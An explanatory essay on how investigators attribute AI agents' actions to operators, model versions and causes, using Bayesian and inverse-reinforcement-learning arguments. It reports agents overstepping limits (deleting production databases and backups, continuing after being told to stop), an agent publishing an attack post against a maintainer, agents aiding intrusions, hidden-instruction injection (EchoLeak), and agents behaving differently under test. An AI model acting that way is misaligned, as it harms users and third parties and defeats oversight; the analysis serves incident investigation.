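# Attributing the actions of AI agents: what observed effects can and cannot establish

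## What is being attributed when an AI agent acts?

An AI agent is a language model together with the software, instructions, tools and memory that let it act in several steps. Besides returning text as a chatbot does, an agent can query a database, send an email or run a program, and it chooses each step based on the result of the last one. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards institute, concentrates on agents that can change "external state", meaning they can make persistent changes outside the agent. Attribution means linking such a change to its source. Investigators of computer intrusions have done this for decades, but agents make it harder because an agent has many parts, which often belong to different companies.

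Suppose a software company keeps patient records for small clinics and runs an AI support agent that handles customers' requests. On a Friday, a physiotherapy clinic asks support to merge some duplicate entries. On Monday, the clinic opens its account and finds every record gone. The missing records are the effect, meaning a change that someone other than the agent's operator can observe. The operator is whoever runs the agent, here the software company. It rents its model from a developer, the firm that trained the model, and keeps its database with a cloud host. The clinic knows none of this. As far as it can tell, an employee, an intruder or a failed disk could have caused the loss.

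### The parts of an agent

Suppose that the support agent did delete the records. Any of its parts could have been responsible.

The model version is one fixed set of trained weights, the numbers that training adjusts. (A checkpoint is a version saved during training.) When a user asks an agent to tidy up, one version may be more likely than another to delete data in bulk, so with a different version the clinic might still have its records. Developers test for this. OpenAI reports in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that the model is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, to take potentially destructive actions, including those that cause data loss.

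The configuration is everything around the weights that shapes behaviour. It includes the prompt, which consists of the operator's standing instructions and the current request. A standing instruction to keep accounts free of stale data might be enough to make an agent delete records it was asked to merge. The configuration also includes the scaffold, or harness, which is the program that calls the model, runs its tool calls and feeds back the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that anyone who tests "an agent" is testing the harness and the model together.

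A scaffold can cause harm by dropping an instruction. Summer Yue told an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete, and to take no action until she said so. Her inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the scaffold shortens a conversation that has grown too long for the model. By her account, which Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog, compaction lost the instruction. The agent continued its clean-up while she typed messages telling it to stop. In the clinic's case, the same fault could have removed the words "duplicates only".

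Memory consists of the notes an agent keeps from one session to the next. An outdated note saying that the clinic had closed its account would make deletion look like routine cleanup. Tools are the functions an agent can call, and a deletion tool might treat an empty filter as a match for every row. Permissions determine what the agent's credentials allow, so a credential that could edit records but not delete them would have prevented the deletion. Safeguards, such as a confirmation step or a program that screens commands, might have been missing or failed to block this command.

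The two remaining parts, the sampling settings and the serving system, are easy to forget. Sampling settings govern how the software chooses each next piece of text from the probabilities the model computes. Under most settings, the same request can lead to a merge on one run and a deletion on another. Anthropic treats variation between runs as normal for all types of agents, so its engineers run several trials of each task. The serving system is the hardware and software that run the model and return its output. A fault there could cut a command short, for example by dropping the final condition from a deletion command so that it applies to everything.

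Together these parts determine the agent's policy, the usually probabilistic rule that maps what the agent has seen to what it does next. Azarang (2026), in *From Traceability to Justifiability*, gives a similar list and stresses that its items vary independently of the source code. Azarang makes an exception for an operator who pins the model, stores the prompts with the code, fixes the tools and retrieves nothing at run time, because identifying the code then identifies the rest. The exception does not cover a company that rents its model and lets staff edit the prompt through a web page.

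### Six levels of attribution

In research on agents, "attribution" has several meanings. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, define agent attribution as finding the operator responsible for deploying the agent. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) uses almost the same term for finding which earlier interactions contributed to an action, and shows that even this narrower question must be made more specific. For the same action on a reservation, an auditor may want to know which policy led to the choice of tool or where the reservation number came from, and the answers are in different parts of the agent's history. *SARC* (2026), a governance framework, requires a record of who requested each action, which agent planned it, which agent executed it, with what tool and under whose authority.

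A claim to have attributed the deletion therefore means little until it names a level. Six are useful:

1. Person or AI: did a human delete the records, or did an agent?
2. Operator: whose agent was it?
3. Run: which session issued the command?
4. Model version: which weights produced it?
5. Component: which part of the configuration mattered?
6. Disposition or instructions: does the model tend to act this way across many situations, or did something in this situation direct it to?

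Answering one of these questions does not answer the next. If the clinic learns that an agent emptied its account, the agent could still belong to the software company, to a reseller with access to the account, or to the clinic's own receptionist, who had connected an assistant to the booking system and forgotten about it. Even if the agent was the company's, the company may have had hundreds of sessions open that weekend, and a single request can pass from an agent that plans the work to another that carries it out.

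Finding the run does not establish the model version either, because the log may contain only a product name, and one name can cover more than one set of weights. OpenAI warns in its system card for GPT-5.6 that its comparison figures for earlier models come from recent snapshots of them and may differ slightly from the figures in previous cards. Azarang found that 16 of 27 model-serving and agent platforms number their configurations by default but refer to them through pointers that can later be redirected.

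Even if the company establishes the exact version, it still has to ask what was different about its agent's prompt, tools or memory, because thousands of other agents may run on the same weights without deleting anything. If it finds that the instruction about stale data made the difference, it still does not know whether the model obeyed a badly worded instruction or generally tends to read instructions too broadly. One run cannot show which, because a tendency is a pattern across many situations.

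Investigators don't have to work through the list in order. A cloud host can often identify the account behind a command immediately without knowing whether a person or an agent was using it.

### Identification and causation

The levels from "person or AI" to "model version" are about identifying what acted. The other two are about causes, meaning factors that would have prevented the action if they had been different. People often argue past each other about an incident because one side is discussing what acted and the other is discussing what caused the action.

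In December 2025, for example, an outage at Amazon affected AWS Cost Explorer, a service cloud customers use to track their spending, in one region. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* relates a Financial Times report that Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, had chosen to delete and re-create an environment. Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and not AI, since the same thing could happen with any developer tool or a manual action. Gizmodo granted that a person could have made the same error, but pointed out that no person had. They can both be right, because Gizmodo's point identifies what acted and Amazon's names a condition without which the action would have failed. But Amazon's argument doesn't show that AI was not a cause. An event can have several causes in this sense, and the outage also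 wouldn't have happened if Kiro had taken a different step, whatever the access controls.

The causes are easier to list in the PocketOS case, where nobody disputes what acted. PocketOS makes software for rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, says in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* that on April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database and backups with a single call to Railway, its cloud provider. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's side. The agent had found an access token on the user's machine with the widest permissions Railway offers. Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the programming interface that the agent called deleted data immediately. The agent was trying to fix a different problem and judged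 deletion a reasonable step. A token limited to some other project would have blocked the call, and a delay would have allowed the deletion to be undone. Railway has since added a delay.

The cause people act on depends partly on what they can change. After a Claude Code agent deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club, its founder, Alexey Grigorev, took several preventive measures. None of them altered the agent, according to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*. This was sensible, since he cannot retrain Claude, but it is not evidence that the model played no part.

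Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, borrow the idea of a chain of causes from aviation and other safety-critical fields. The chain begins with system factors, such as training data, the system prompt and the scaffold. It continues with contextual factors, which are the task, the tools and the information the agent encountered. It ends, closest to the harm, with what they call cognitive errors, in which the agent overlooks something, misunderstands it, chooses badly or executes badly. The term refers to observable flaws in behaviour and does not imply a human-like mind. An explanation of the clinic's case should include all three kinds of cause. The agent may have misunderstood "duplicates" because the tool's description was vague, and the description reached the model unchecked because nobody had written a check into the scaffold.

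The test of what would have prevented the action has its own limits. If the stale memory note and the loose prompt were each sufficient for the deletion, changing either one alone would not have prevented it, so the test identifies neither as a cause. The result also depends on which alternative is considered, since "a different model" could mean one that asks first or one that deletes more readily. Because agents are probabilistic, a change would often have made the deletion less likely without ruling it out.

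Attributing an agent's action to the wrong source leads people to repair the wrong component or blame the wrong party. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warns of the first mistake when it compares three disclosures from the summer of 2026 about agents that reached outside systems during tests. OpenAI described a containment failure, Anthropic a misconfigured test environment, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) a test with deliberate internet access, so the same remedy will not work for all three. People can also credit the wrong component. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes an evaluation in which much of a newer model's apparent improvement disappeared after an engineer fixed a defect in the harness.

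### Who sees what

How fully an observer can answer these questions depends on their position. The table gives the usual position of five observers, using the clinic's case as an example.

| Observer | In the clinic's case | Usually sees | Usually does not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected party | The clinic | The missing records and its own request | Whether an agent acted, and everything behind it |
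| Intermediary platform | The cloud host | The command, its time and the credential | Who or what sent the command, and why |
| Operator | The software company | Prompts, tool calls and results, if it kept them | The weights, the training and sometimes the full reasoning text |
| Developer | The firm that trained the model and, here, serves it | Model inputs and outputs by account; changes between versions | The operator's own code and what the tools did outside |
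| Invited investigator | An outside expert whom one of the companies lets in | Whatever that company hands over | Whatever nobody kept or someone withholds |

PocketOS's customers were in the same position as the clinic. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident entry with an AI-generated summary, lists lost reservations and customer records among the harms, although Railway later recovered the database. Railway was the intermediary, and Abdelwahab writes that its interface handled the request as it would one from a person at a command line or an automated build. The command he prints does not show a motive. His account of what the agent was trying to fix presumably comes from the customer.

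An operator has far more evidence, above all the transcript, which records one run's inputs, tool calls, results and any reasoning text. But an agent's statements in the transcript don't establish the effect. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends by announcing a booking, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Similarly, the support agent may have closed the clinic's request with a note that it had merged the duplicates, which would not show that it had. The operator also doesn't always get the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts. AISI ran its own test but received only the provider's summary of the reasoning, and it cautions that a summary may be less faithful than the original.

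The developer sees nearly the opposite of what the clinic sees. The company that serves the model can see each call and the account behind it, but not the outside events that prompted the call. Those outside can see the events but not the calls, so neither side can link an agent to an account on its own. Chocron and colleagues call this an observability gap. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had only the outside view when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. If a third company hosts the model, that company holds the log and the developer may have no record. If an operator runs the weights on its own machines, no one else has a log of the model calls.

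Investigators without inside access must rely on public information. Ezell and colleagues used it to analyse EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let hidden instructions in an email extract private data. They could not tell whether the model had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests or had recognised the difference and complied anyway. They write that an investigator would need the activity logs, the model's reasoning traces, and the documentation of Copilot's defences and the later patch to determine which had happened.

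## Why can different agents leave the same effects?

In the EchoLeak case, the same data would have leaked whether the model misread the hidden commands or knowingly obeyed them. Statisticians call two explanations observationally equivalent when everything an observer could see has the same probability under both. No analysis of the observations can then tell the explanations apart.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states the condition for tests of AI models. Let θ and θ′ be two hypotheses about an agent, and let D be any set of data that a test of the agent might produce. The hypotheses are equivalent under that test if

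P(D | θ) = P(D | θ′) for every possible D.

Any procedure for choosing between θ and θ′ can use only D, so it picks θ exactly as often when θ′ is true as when θ is. Collecting more data from the same test does not change this.

Whether two agents are equivalent depends on what the observer can see. Suppose the software company in the clinic's case runs two model versions, and both send the same deletion commands to the database equally often. The cloud host sees only the commands, so it can't tell which version sent them, however many it collects. The company also has the transcripts, so it can tell the versions apart if one usually writes out a plan before deleting anything and the other doesn't.

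### Situations that never arose

Two agents can also look alike because the situation in which they differ has not come up. Suppose one version of the support agent empties an account whenever it finds more than 50 duplicates, and an otherwise identical version never does. As long as no clinic has more than 50 duplicates, both versions leave the same effects.

Santos-Grueiro turns this observation into a theorem about safety tests. The theorem assumes that a test covers a finite number of situations, that agents may respond to cues that distinguish a test from ordinary use, and that two of the hypotheses under consideration agree in every tested situation but differ elsewhere. The test then cannot identify which of the two is true. The last assumption nearly restates the conclusion, so the theorem is worrying only to the extent that the rival hypothesis is plausible. An investigator who knows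 how a developer trained a model may have good reason to dismiss the idea that it behaves well in every test and badly everywhere else, but that reason comes from knowledge of the training, not from the test results.

Knowing that an agent is competent helps, but it does not remove the problem. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments. Treatment 1 works for 60% of its patients and treatment 0 for 40%, and the system has learned these rates exactly. Two in five of these patients have good blood pressure. Which treatment will the system choose for people who also take a second drug that gives all of them good blood pressure?

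The answer depends on the system's internal model of how the treatments work, and Bellot and colleagues construct two models that fit all the past observations equally well. In one, treatment 1 would work for 80% of the new patients and treatment 0 for 20%, while in the other, treatment 1 would work for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%. The predictions can differ this much because three patients in five did not have good blood pressure, and nobody has seen how such patients respond once a drug corrects it. Two systems with identical histories could therefore choose different treatments.

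The history still narrows the possible difference between the success rates of treatment 1 and treatment 0. Without any data, the difference could be anywhere from −1 to 1, but with the data it must be between −0.4 and 0.8. Because that range includes zero, an observer cannot exclude either choice. In other cases the range might lie entirely above or below zero, which is more likely when the new condition was already common among past patients. If the system learns only that some condition has changed, but not how, the range is again −1 to 1.

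### Effects carry no more information than the transcript

Information theory puts an upper limit on what effects can reveal. Let S be the source of an action, for example the model version. Let T be the full transcript of the run and E the effects. The source influences the effects only through what the agent does, and a truly full transcript records everything the agent does. Under that condition, the data processing inequality applies:

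I(S; E) ≤ I(S; T).

I stands for mutual information, which measures how much, on average, knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In words, the effects carry no more information about the source than the transcript does, and usually less. For example, two versions might give different reasons for the same deletion command, but the database receives only the command.

Evidence outside the transcript, such as a billing record or a network address, can still point to an operator. The inequality describes an average over many possible cases, so a transcript can sometimes make an investigator less certain. In a single case, the effects alone might point strongly to one version, and the transcript might then show an odd instruction that either version would have followed. The investigator would be right to be less certain after reading it.

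Santos-Grueiro applies the same inequality to a different chain, in which the setting (test or ordinary use) affects what the agent observes, which in turn affects what it does. An agent can behave differently in the two settings only to the extent that it can tell them apart. For example, if tests and ordinary use are equally common, and the agent's observations carry 0.005 nats of information about which setting it is in (a nat is about 1.44 bits), the probability of any action can differ between the settings by at most 10 percentage points. So the more closely tests resemble ordinary use, the less an agent's behavior in ordinary use can differ from its behavior in tests.

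### Base rates and likelihood ratios

Most candidates are not exactly equivalent. One of them makes the evidence at least slightly more probable than the others do, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the resulting shift:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds compare two candidates before the evidence is considered, and the posterior odds compare them afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one candidate is the source, divided by its probability if the other is.

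Suppose a company splits its traffic between two model versions. Version A handles 90% of runs and does some harmful act in 1% of them, while version B handles 10% and does the same act in 3%. In 10,000 runs, A would do the act 90 times and B 30 times, so after one such act, B is only 25% likely to be the source. Although B is three times as prone to the act, A is the more likely source because it handles nine times as many runs.

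The base rate has to come from the runs that could have produced the effect. If the company sends 60% of its database work to version B, and only database work could have caused the damage, the prior odds become 3 to 2 and B is about 82% likely to be the source. An investigator who used the company-wide split would blame the less likely version.

Evidence from many runs can overcome a low base rate if the investigator knows that all the runs used one version, for example because the operator had fixed the version for a customer's account. Each harmful run multiplies the odds for B by 3, and each harmless run multiplies them by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98. If the version is in fact B, the average gain per run in natural logarithms is

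0.03 × ln(0.03/0.01) + 0.97 × ln(0.97/0.99) ≈ 0.0132 nats.

To raise the odds from 1:9 to 19:1, or 95% confidence, the investigator needs a combined likelihood ratio of 171. Its natural logarithm is about 5.14, and dividing that by 0.0132 gives about 390 independent runs on average.

The odds depend heavily on chance. Version B does the harmful act about 12 times in 390 runs on average, and exactly 12 would give odds of 26 to 1 for B. But about one time in six, B does it 8 times or fewer, and the odds still favour A. If the company picks a version at random for each run, the investigator cannot combine the runs, and each harmful act has a 25% chance of having come from B, however many acts there are.

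### Runs that share a cause

Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if the runs are independent, meaning that, for a given version, the result of one run does not change the probability of a result in another. Runs with a shared cause are not independent.

Suppose ten runs of the support agent read the same outdated note about a closed account, and all ten delete records. The note may be so persuasive that once one run has acted on it, the others almost certainly will too, whichever version they use. The first deletion then contributes a ratio of 3, the other nine contribute ratios close to 1, and the odds for version B stay near 1 to 3. An investigator who treated the runs as independent would instead multiply ten ratios of 3 to get 59,049, and conclude that the odds for B are 6,561 to 1.

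Steps within a single run are linked even more closely, since each depends on the ones before it. An agent that issues twenty deletion commands after one misreading has made one mistake, and all twenty may be hardly better evidence about its version than the first. Similarly, hundreds of harmless runs on one routine request provide little evidence about how a version handles an unusual one.

### When one match is enough

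A single observation can outweigh a very low base rate if it would be rare for anyone but the suspect. Suppose an agent broke into a system using a secret access key. The suspected operator's agent would have held that key with probability 1/2, and a stranger's agent with probability 1/10,000, so the likelihood ratio is 5,000. If the investigator starts with odds of 1 to 999 that the suspect was responsible, because a thousand operators seemed equally plausible, the use of the key raises those odds to about 5 to 1.

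This evidence is strong almost entirely because so few strangers hold the key. If the investigator became certain that the suspect held it, the ratio would only double. If the key had leaked, so that one stranger in a hundred held it, the ratio would fall to 50 and the odds to about 1 to 20. An investigator who relies on matching credentials, as in the Hugging Face case, therefore needs to find out who else could have had them. Tests that identify a model from its answers use the same principle by looking for answers that one model gives often and others give rarely.

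A match can also be strong evidence at one level of attribution and useless at another. If the suspected operator gave the key to agents running on both version A and version B, the key is good evidence of who the operator was, but its likelihood ratio between the versions is 1, so it doesn't help tell them apart.

### When the true source is not on the list

Posterior odds compare only the candidates that the investigator thought of. Suppose an investigator examines 100 independent runs from one account and finds ten harmful acts. If versions A and B are the only candidates, and the starting odds are again 1 to 9, the odds for B come to more than 1,000 to 1. But B would commit ten or more harmful acts in fewer than one in a thousand such sets of 100 runs, so its odds are high only because A fits the evidence even worse.

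Suppose the account was really running an unlisted version C, which does the harmful act in 10% of runs. Collecting more data would make the investigator more confident in B. If the investigator had given C a starting probability of only 1%, C would have come out about 20 times as likely as B. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) mentions the same danger in research that infers people's goals from their behaviour, where a wrong model of a person can lead to highly confident but disastrous decisions.

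One safeguard is to check whether the best candidate fits the evidence well in its own right, which version B does not. But this check works only if the missing source behaves differently from the listed ones. If the clinic's receptionist had connected an assistant that sends the same deletion command as the software company's agent, the company's agent would fit the evidence well even though it wasn't the source. The investigator can also reserve some probability for "none of these", but must then estimate, largely by guesswork, how probable the evidence would be under a source that nobody has described.

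### Inferring goals from behaviour

Working out what an agent was trying to achieve is harder than identifying which agent acted. Researchers study this problem mathematically in inverse reinforcement learning, where they infer a reward function from an agent's behaviour. The function gives each state of the world a number for how much the agent gains by being in it.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, call the main obstacle degeneracy, by which they mean that a large set of reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. They describe that set exactly. Let R list the reward in each state, and let P contain the probabilities of moving from one state to another under the observed policy. Let Q contain the same probabilities for some alternative action. The observed policy is optimal if, for every alternative action,

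(P − Q)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and I is the identity matrix. The expression (I − γP)⁻¹R gives the total reward the agent can expect from each state onwards. The inequality therefore means the agent would gain nothing by switching to another action for one step and then returning to its policy.

A reward of zero in every state always satisfies this condition, because every behaviour then earns the same total, so no observation can rule that reward out. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also note that multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, never changes what an agent does. They regard this ambiguity as harmless, like the choice between counting money in dollars or in cents.

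Their example of a more serious ambiguity is an agent on a grid that always takes a shortest path to a square x. The agent may value only x, or it may also place a smaller value on another square, y, and pass through y whenever a shortest path allows it. On that grid, both explanations predict the same routes. Ng and Russell suggest choosing the reward function that makes the observed policy beat its alternatives by the widest margin. This rule selects a reward function but gives no evidence that the agent has it.

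Ng and Russell assume that the agent acts optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption, which makes far more explanations possible. They describe an agent as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy and contains all the agent's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy, p(R). In the clinic's case, an agent that wanted to merge duplicates but made a mistake could have the same policy as an agent that wanted the records gone and acted competently.

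They first show that any reward function fits any policy, because one can always choose a planner that ignores the reward and produces the observed policy. A second construction starts from any explanation that fits, changes the sign of every reward, and replaces the planner with one that pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives. The two reversals cancel out, so the policy stays the same. An agent that skilfully pursues a goal is therefore indistinguishable from one that has the opposite goal and always fails at it.

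A preference for simplicity does not eliminate these explanations, although common sense would reject most of them as contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. By this measure, some of the most absurd explanations are among the simplest. One gives a reward of 1 for whatever the agent actually does and 0 for everything else, with a planner that always takes the highest immediate reward. Given a description of the policy, this explanation requires very little extra code. Reversing the signs also adds almost nothing to a program's length.

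The weaker part of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is their claim that the explanation people would accept is more complex than these. They offer it as a conjecture, based on how intricate human biases are and how much people disagree about what is rational. The measure of complexity also depends on the programming language, so the results hold only for languages that can express the relevant operations briefly. But even if the conjecture were false, simplicity would still not separate a goal from its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann write about human preferences, but the mathematics requires only a policy, so it also covers AI agents.

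Explanations that produce the same policy imply the same behavior in every situation, so an investigator who only wants to predict the agent can ignore the difference between them. The difference matters to a developer who plans to change the agent, because the same change could have different results. For example, better planning would help a support agent that wanted to merge duplicates, but would make one that wanted the records gone more dangerous.

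### How to narrow the candidates

An investigator can respond to the results on goals in several ways. The first is to add assumptions. People often agree about what others want and where they have gone wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. An investigator might similarly assume that training has made the support agent try to do what customers ask, in which case a blunder is a better explanation than a wish to destroy records. Knowledge of how the developer trained the model might justify this assumption, but the behaviour alone cannot.

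Observing the agent in different environments also helps. Amin and Singh move the walls on their grid so that x becomes hard to reach and y easy. If the agent then heads for y, it must value y. They also prove that an experimenter who can design any environment needs only a small number of environments. The experimenter first offers the agent direct choices between pairs of states, discarding the less valued state each time, until the most and least valued states are found. For every other state, the experimenter then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjusts the gamble until the agent switches its choice. The switching point shows how much the agent values the state. With d states and a permitted error of ε, the number of experiments grows only as log(d/ε), because each experiment tests many states at once. For 100 states and an error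 of 0.01, this comes to about 21 experiments.

By contrast, a single environment can leave large errors. In simulations on a grid of 100 squares, where the highest reward was 10, the best single-environment method that Amin and Singh tried had an average error of more than 5 on the square it misjudged most. They therefore suggest that experimenters with limited control pick the available environment guaranteed to eliminate the most remaining candidates. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) develops this approach for human experts, whose time is expensive. Bellot and colleagues find that they can predict an agent's future choices within tighter limits when they observe it in several environments.

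Researchers have recently applied these ideas to language models. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) estimates a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single best guess, so a wide distribution means that many goals still fit. *Learning from Failures* (2025) focuses on examples that the inferred reward gets wrong or leaves ambiguous, and reports that this makes the result sharper and more stable. Both methods still require assumptions. For example, the width of a distribution is informative only if the true reward is among those it covers.

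In the clinic's case, an investigator could set up a dummy account with old records that have no duplicates and recent records that do. An agent that takes the instruction about stale data too broadly would probably delete the old records, while one that misunderstands "merge" would probably keep those and delete the recent duplicates instead of combining them. Investigators could not distinguish these explanations from the original incident because either mistake would have emptied the account.

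Such tests have weaker guarantees than Amin and Singh's theorem, which requires an agent that always acts optimally and an experimenter who controls everything about its environment. An agent that makes mistakes may fail the dummy test for a new reason, and one that recognises the account as a dummy may behave differently there. The investigator also needs the agent as it was when it deleted the records, because the results apply to a different agent if the company has since changed the model version or the prompt.

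## Can an outsider tell that an AI agent acted, and which model it ran on?

The clinic could not set up that dummy account, because the agent belongs to someone else. Victims and platforms usually have to work from the commands, messages, timestamps and network addresses that reached their own systems.

Speed can show that a person did not type the commands by hand, but it does not separate an agent from a script, which is a list of commands prepared in advance. Nobody types a correct database query every few seconds for an hour, but either an agent or a script could send queries at that rate. Regular timing does not separate them either, because a scheduler can start any program every four hours. Slow or uneven timing does not prove that a person acted, since an agent may be waiting for its operator's approval or for its provider to lift a usage limit.

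Phrasing is more informative. In February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a code change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. Willison judged the change "clearly AI generated" and noticed crab and lobster emoji in the profile, which suggested the agent software OpenClaw. The account turned out to be an OpenClaw agent. But phrasing is evidence about who wrote a text, and someone else may have submitted it. For example, a programmer can submit a model's code and comments from a personal account.

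A defender can also plant text that only a language model would obey. For example, a file on a server might tell the reader to add an odd word to the next request. A script would ignore the instruction and a person would find it absurd, so a visitor who complies is almost certainly passing the file to a language model. But the visitor could still be a human intruder who uses a chatbot to summarise files. If the word never appears, the defender learns little, because an agent may not have read the file or may have recognised the trick.

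### The intrusion that Sysdig observed

On May 10, 2026, an attacker broke into a marimo notebook, a programming tool, that was reachable from the internet. The attacker took two cloud credentials from it and used them to fetch a private login key, then entered a gateway server with that key and copied an internal database from there. Clark (2026), in *AI agent at the wheel*, calls this the first intrusion driven by an AI agent that his team at the security company Sysdig has captured.

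Clark assumes the attack was automated and asks whether someone wrote the commands beforehand or a language model composed them during the attack. His evidence comes mainly from eight short sessions on the gateway server, which together took 113 seconds. He finds four signs that a model composed the commands.

The first is the choice of tables. Nothing on the server revealed which application the database belonged to, yet the attacker requested six particular tables, most of which fit Langflow, a tool for building AI workflows. One of them, "credential", does not exist in any Langflow release. Clark infers that a model guessed the names from general knowledge, since the author of a tested script would have used the right ones. However, eight seconds before first requesting "credential", the attacker had asked the database for a list of its tables. If the name was on that list, the attacker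 did not have to guess. Choosing from a list just received is still a sign of adaptation, but a script that searches for promising names can do it, as can a person.

The second sign is a comment in Chinese, meaning "See what else we can do", above a block of commands. Clark argues that a prepared script would have no need for such a comment, and that a person could not have left it while working at such speed from six network addresses. The addresses are weaker evidence than he suggests, because by his own account the attacker's traffic went through Cloudflare Workers, which spread the requests over many addresses and could have done the same for a person. Clark describes the pace as "sub-second" in one sentence and as one block of commands every ten seconds in another. Eight sessions in 113 seconds come to about one every 14 seconds. Most people could not compose such commands at that pace,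 but they could paste them from a chatbot.

Clark's third sign is the form of the commands. They printed separators between results, cut long output short, discarded error messages, switched off page-by-page display and bundled six queries into one call. These habits suit a model that must read the output and can take in only a limited amount of it. Clark concedes that any one of them can appear in a script written by a person, and relies on finding all five together. But the habits are not independent, because anyone who writes output for another program to read is likely to adopt several at once. A model might also have shown the same habits if it had written the whole script the day before.

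Clark's last sign is the strongest evidence that something was reading the results. The attacker displayed a file containing the database password and used the password in a query 13 seconds later. The attacker also picked the login key from a list that had arrived 20 seconds earlier. Clark acknowledges that a script could do this if its author had written enough code to parse the output.

The four signs make a live agent much more likely than a conventional script. They do less to rule out a person pasting commands from a chatbot, or a script that a model wrote in advance with a few parsing steps. Clark has no records from the attacker's side that could exclude these explanations, and he does not name a model. His timeline also leaves enough time for a person to read the results and decide what to do next. He puts the whole attack at under an hour, but the events he lists span almost 69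 minutes, with about an hour between the start of the credential theft and the first use of a stolen credential.

### When an attacker's own logs survive

In another 2026 case, investigators obtained the kind of records that Clark lacked. An attacker had copied his AI agents onto someone else's server. According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), the server's owner discovered him, downloaded his working directory and gave it to researchers at OALABS (Open Analysis).

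The directory held more than 1,000 sessions of two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. According to the researchers' account, reposted as *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, the sessions contained the attacker's prompts, the tools the agents used, the models' reasoning text and any policy violations. The researchers had so much material that they had Claude write a program to sort it. Other files detailed breaches of at least 14 companies.

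Because they had these records, the researchers did not have to infer an agent's involvement from the style of its commands. They could also see how the attacker and the agents divided the work. VPN Central's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation and Data Theft* reports that Claude did most of it, from scanning for exposed services to reviewing stolen data, while the attacker repeatedly described the operation as an authorised security test. Codex helped with research and refused some requests, such as to scan live targets without authorisation.

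Help Net Security reports that the attacker's prompts were often vague and showed little skill, but that Claude still found possible vulnerabilities, wrote the code to exploit them and checked that the access worked. A victim who saw only those actions might have concluded that an experienced intruder was responsible, so the apparent skill of an attack is a poor guide to the skill of the person behind it.

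Even logs this complete can point to the wrong person. The attacker had copied a Claude installation that once belonged to a software developer. VPN Central adds that he moved whole installations, including session histories, between servers, and that the logs contain work on a résumé and job applications. An investigator would have to establish who wrote each session before treating the résumé as the attacker's. If the copied installation was still using the developer's account, Anthropic's records would also have pointed to the developer.

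Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* draws on similar material, prompt logs from computers that ran Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or Gemini. Hackers ranging from beginners to experts had exposed the logs by accident, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Such a collection overrepresents careless attackers, so it cannot show what share of intrusions involve agents, but it could help test Clark's signs. Researchers could take attacks that an agent is known to have carried out and count how often separators or shortened output appear in the victims' system records, compared with attacks by people and by ordinary scripts. They would need those counts to estimate a likelihood ratio for the signs.

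### Did a person direct the agent?

Knowing that an agent acted does not show how much its operator told it to do. This was the central question in the matplotlib case. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed crabby-rathbun's request because the project requires a human to be involved in new code contributions. The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, then published a blog post of about 1,100 words that accused him by name of prejudice and gatekeeping.

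In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh considered it self-evident that an AI had written and uploaded the text, and gave two possible explanations for the agent's behaviour. Someone might have told the agent to write the post, or to retaliate against anyone who crossed it. Alternatively, the behaviour might have developed from the agent's "soul document", a file describing its personality that both the operator and the agent can edit. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* used the more cautious phrase "alleged AI agent".

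A reader, Robert Lehmann, showed Shambaugh how to extract the account's public activity. Shambaugh found that the agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, from a Tuesday evening to the Friday morning. It published the attack 8 hours into this 59-hour stretch, and he took the pattern as good evidence that it was acting autonomously at the time. He also tried to work out the operator's habits from the hours of activity, but much of the activity was replies to other people, so its timing probably reflected when American users were awake.

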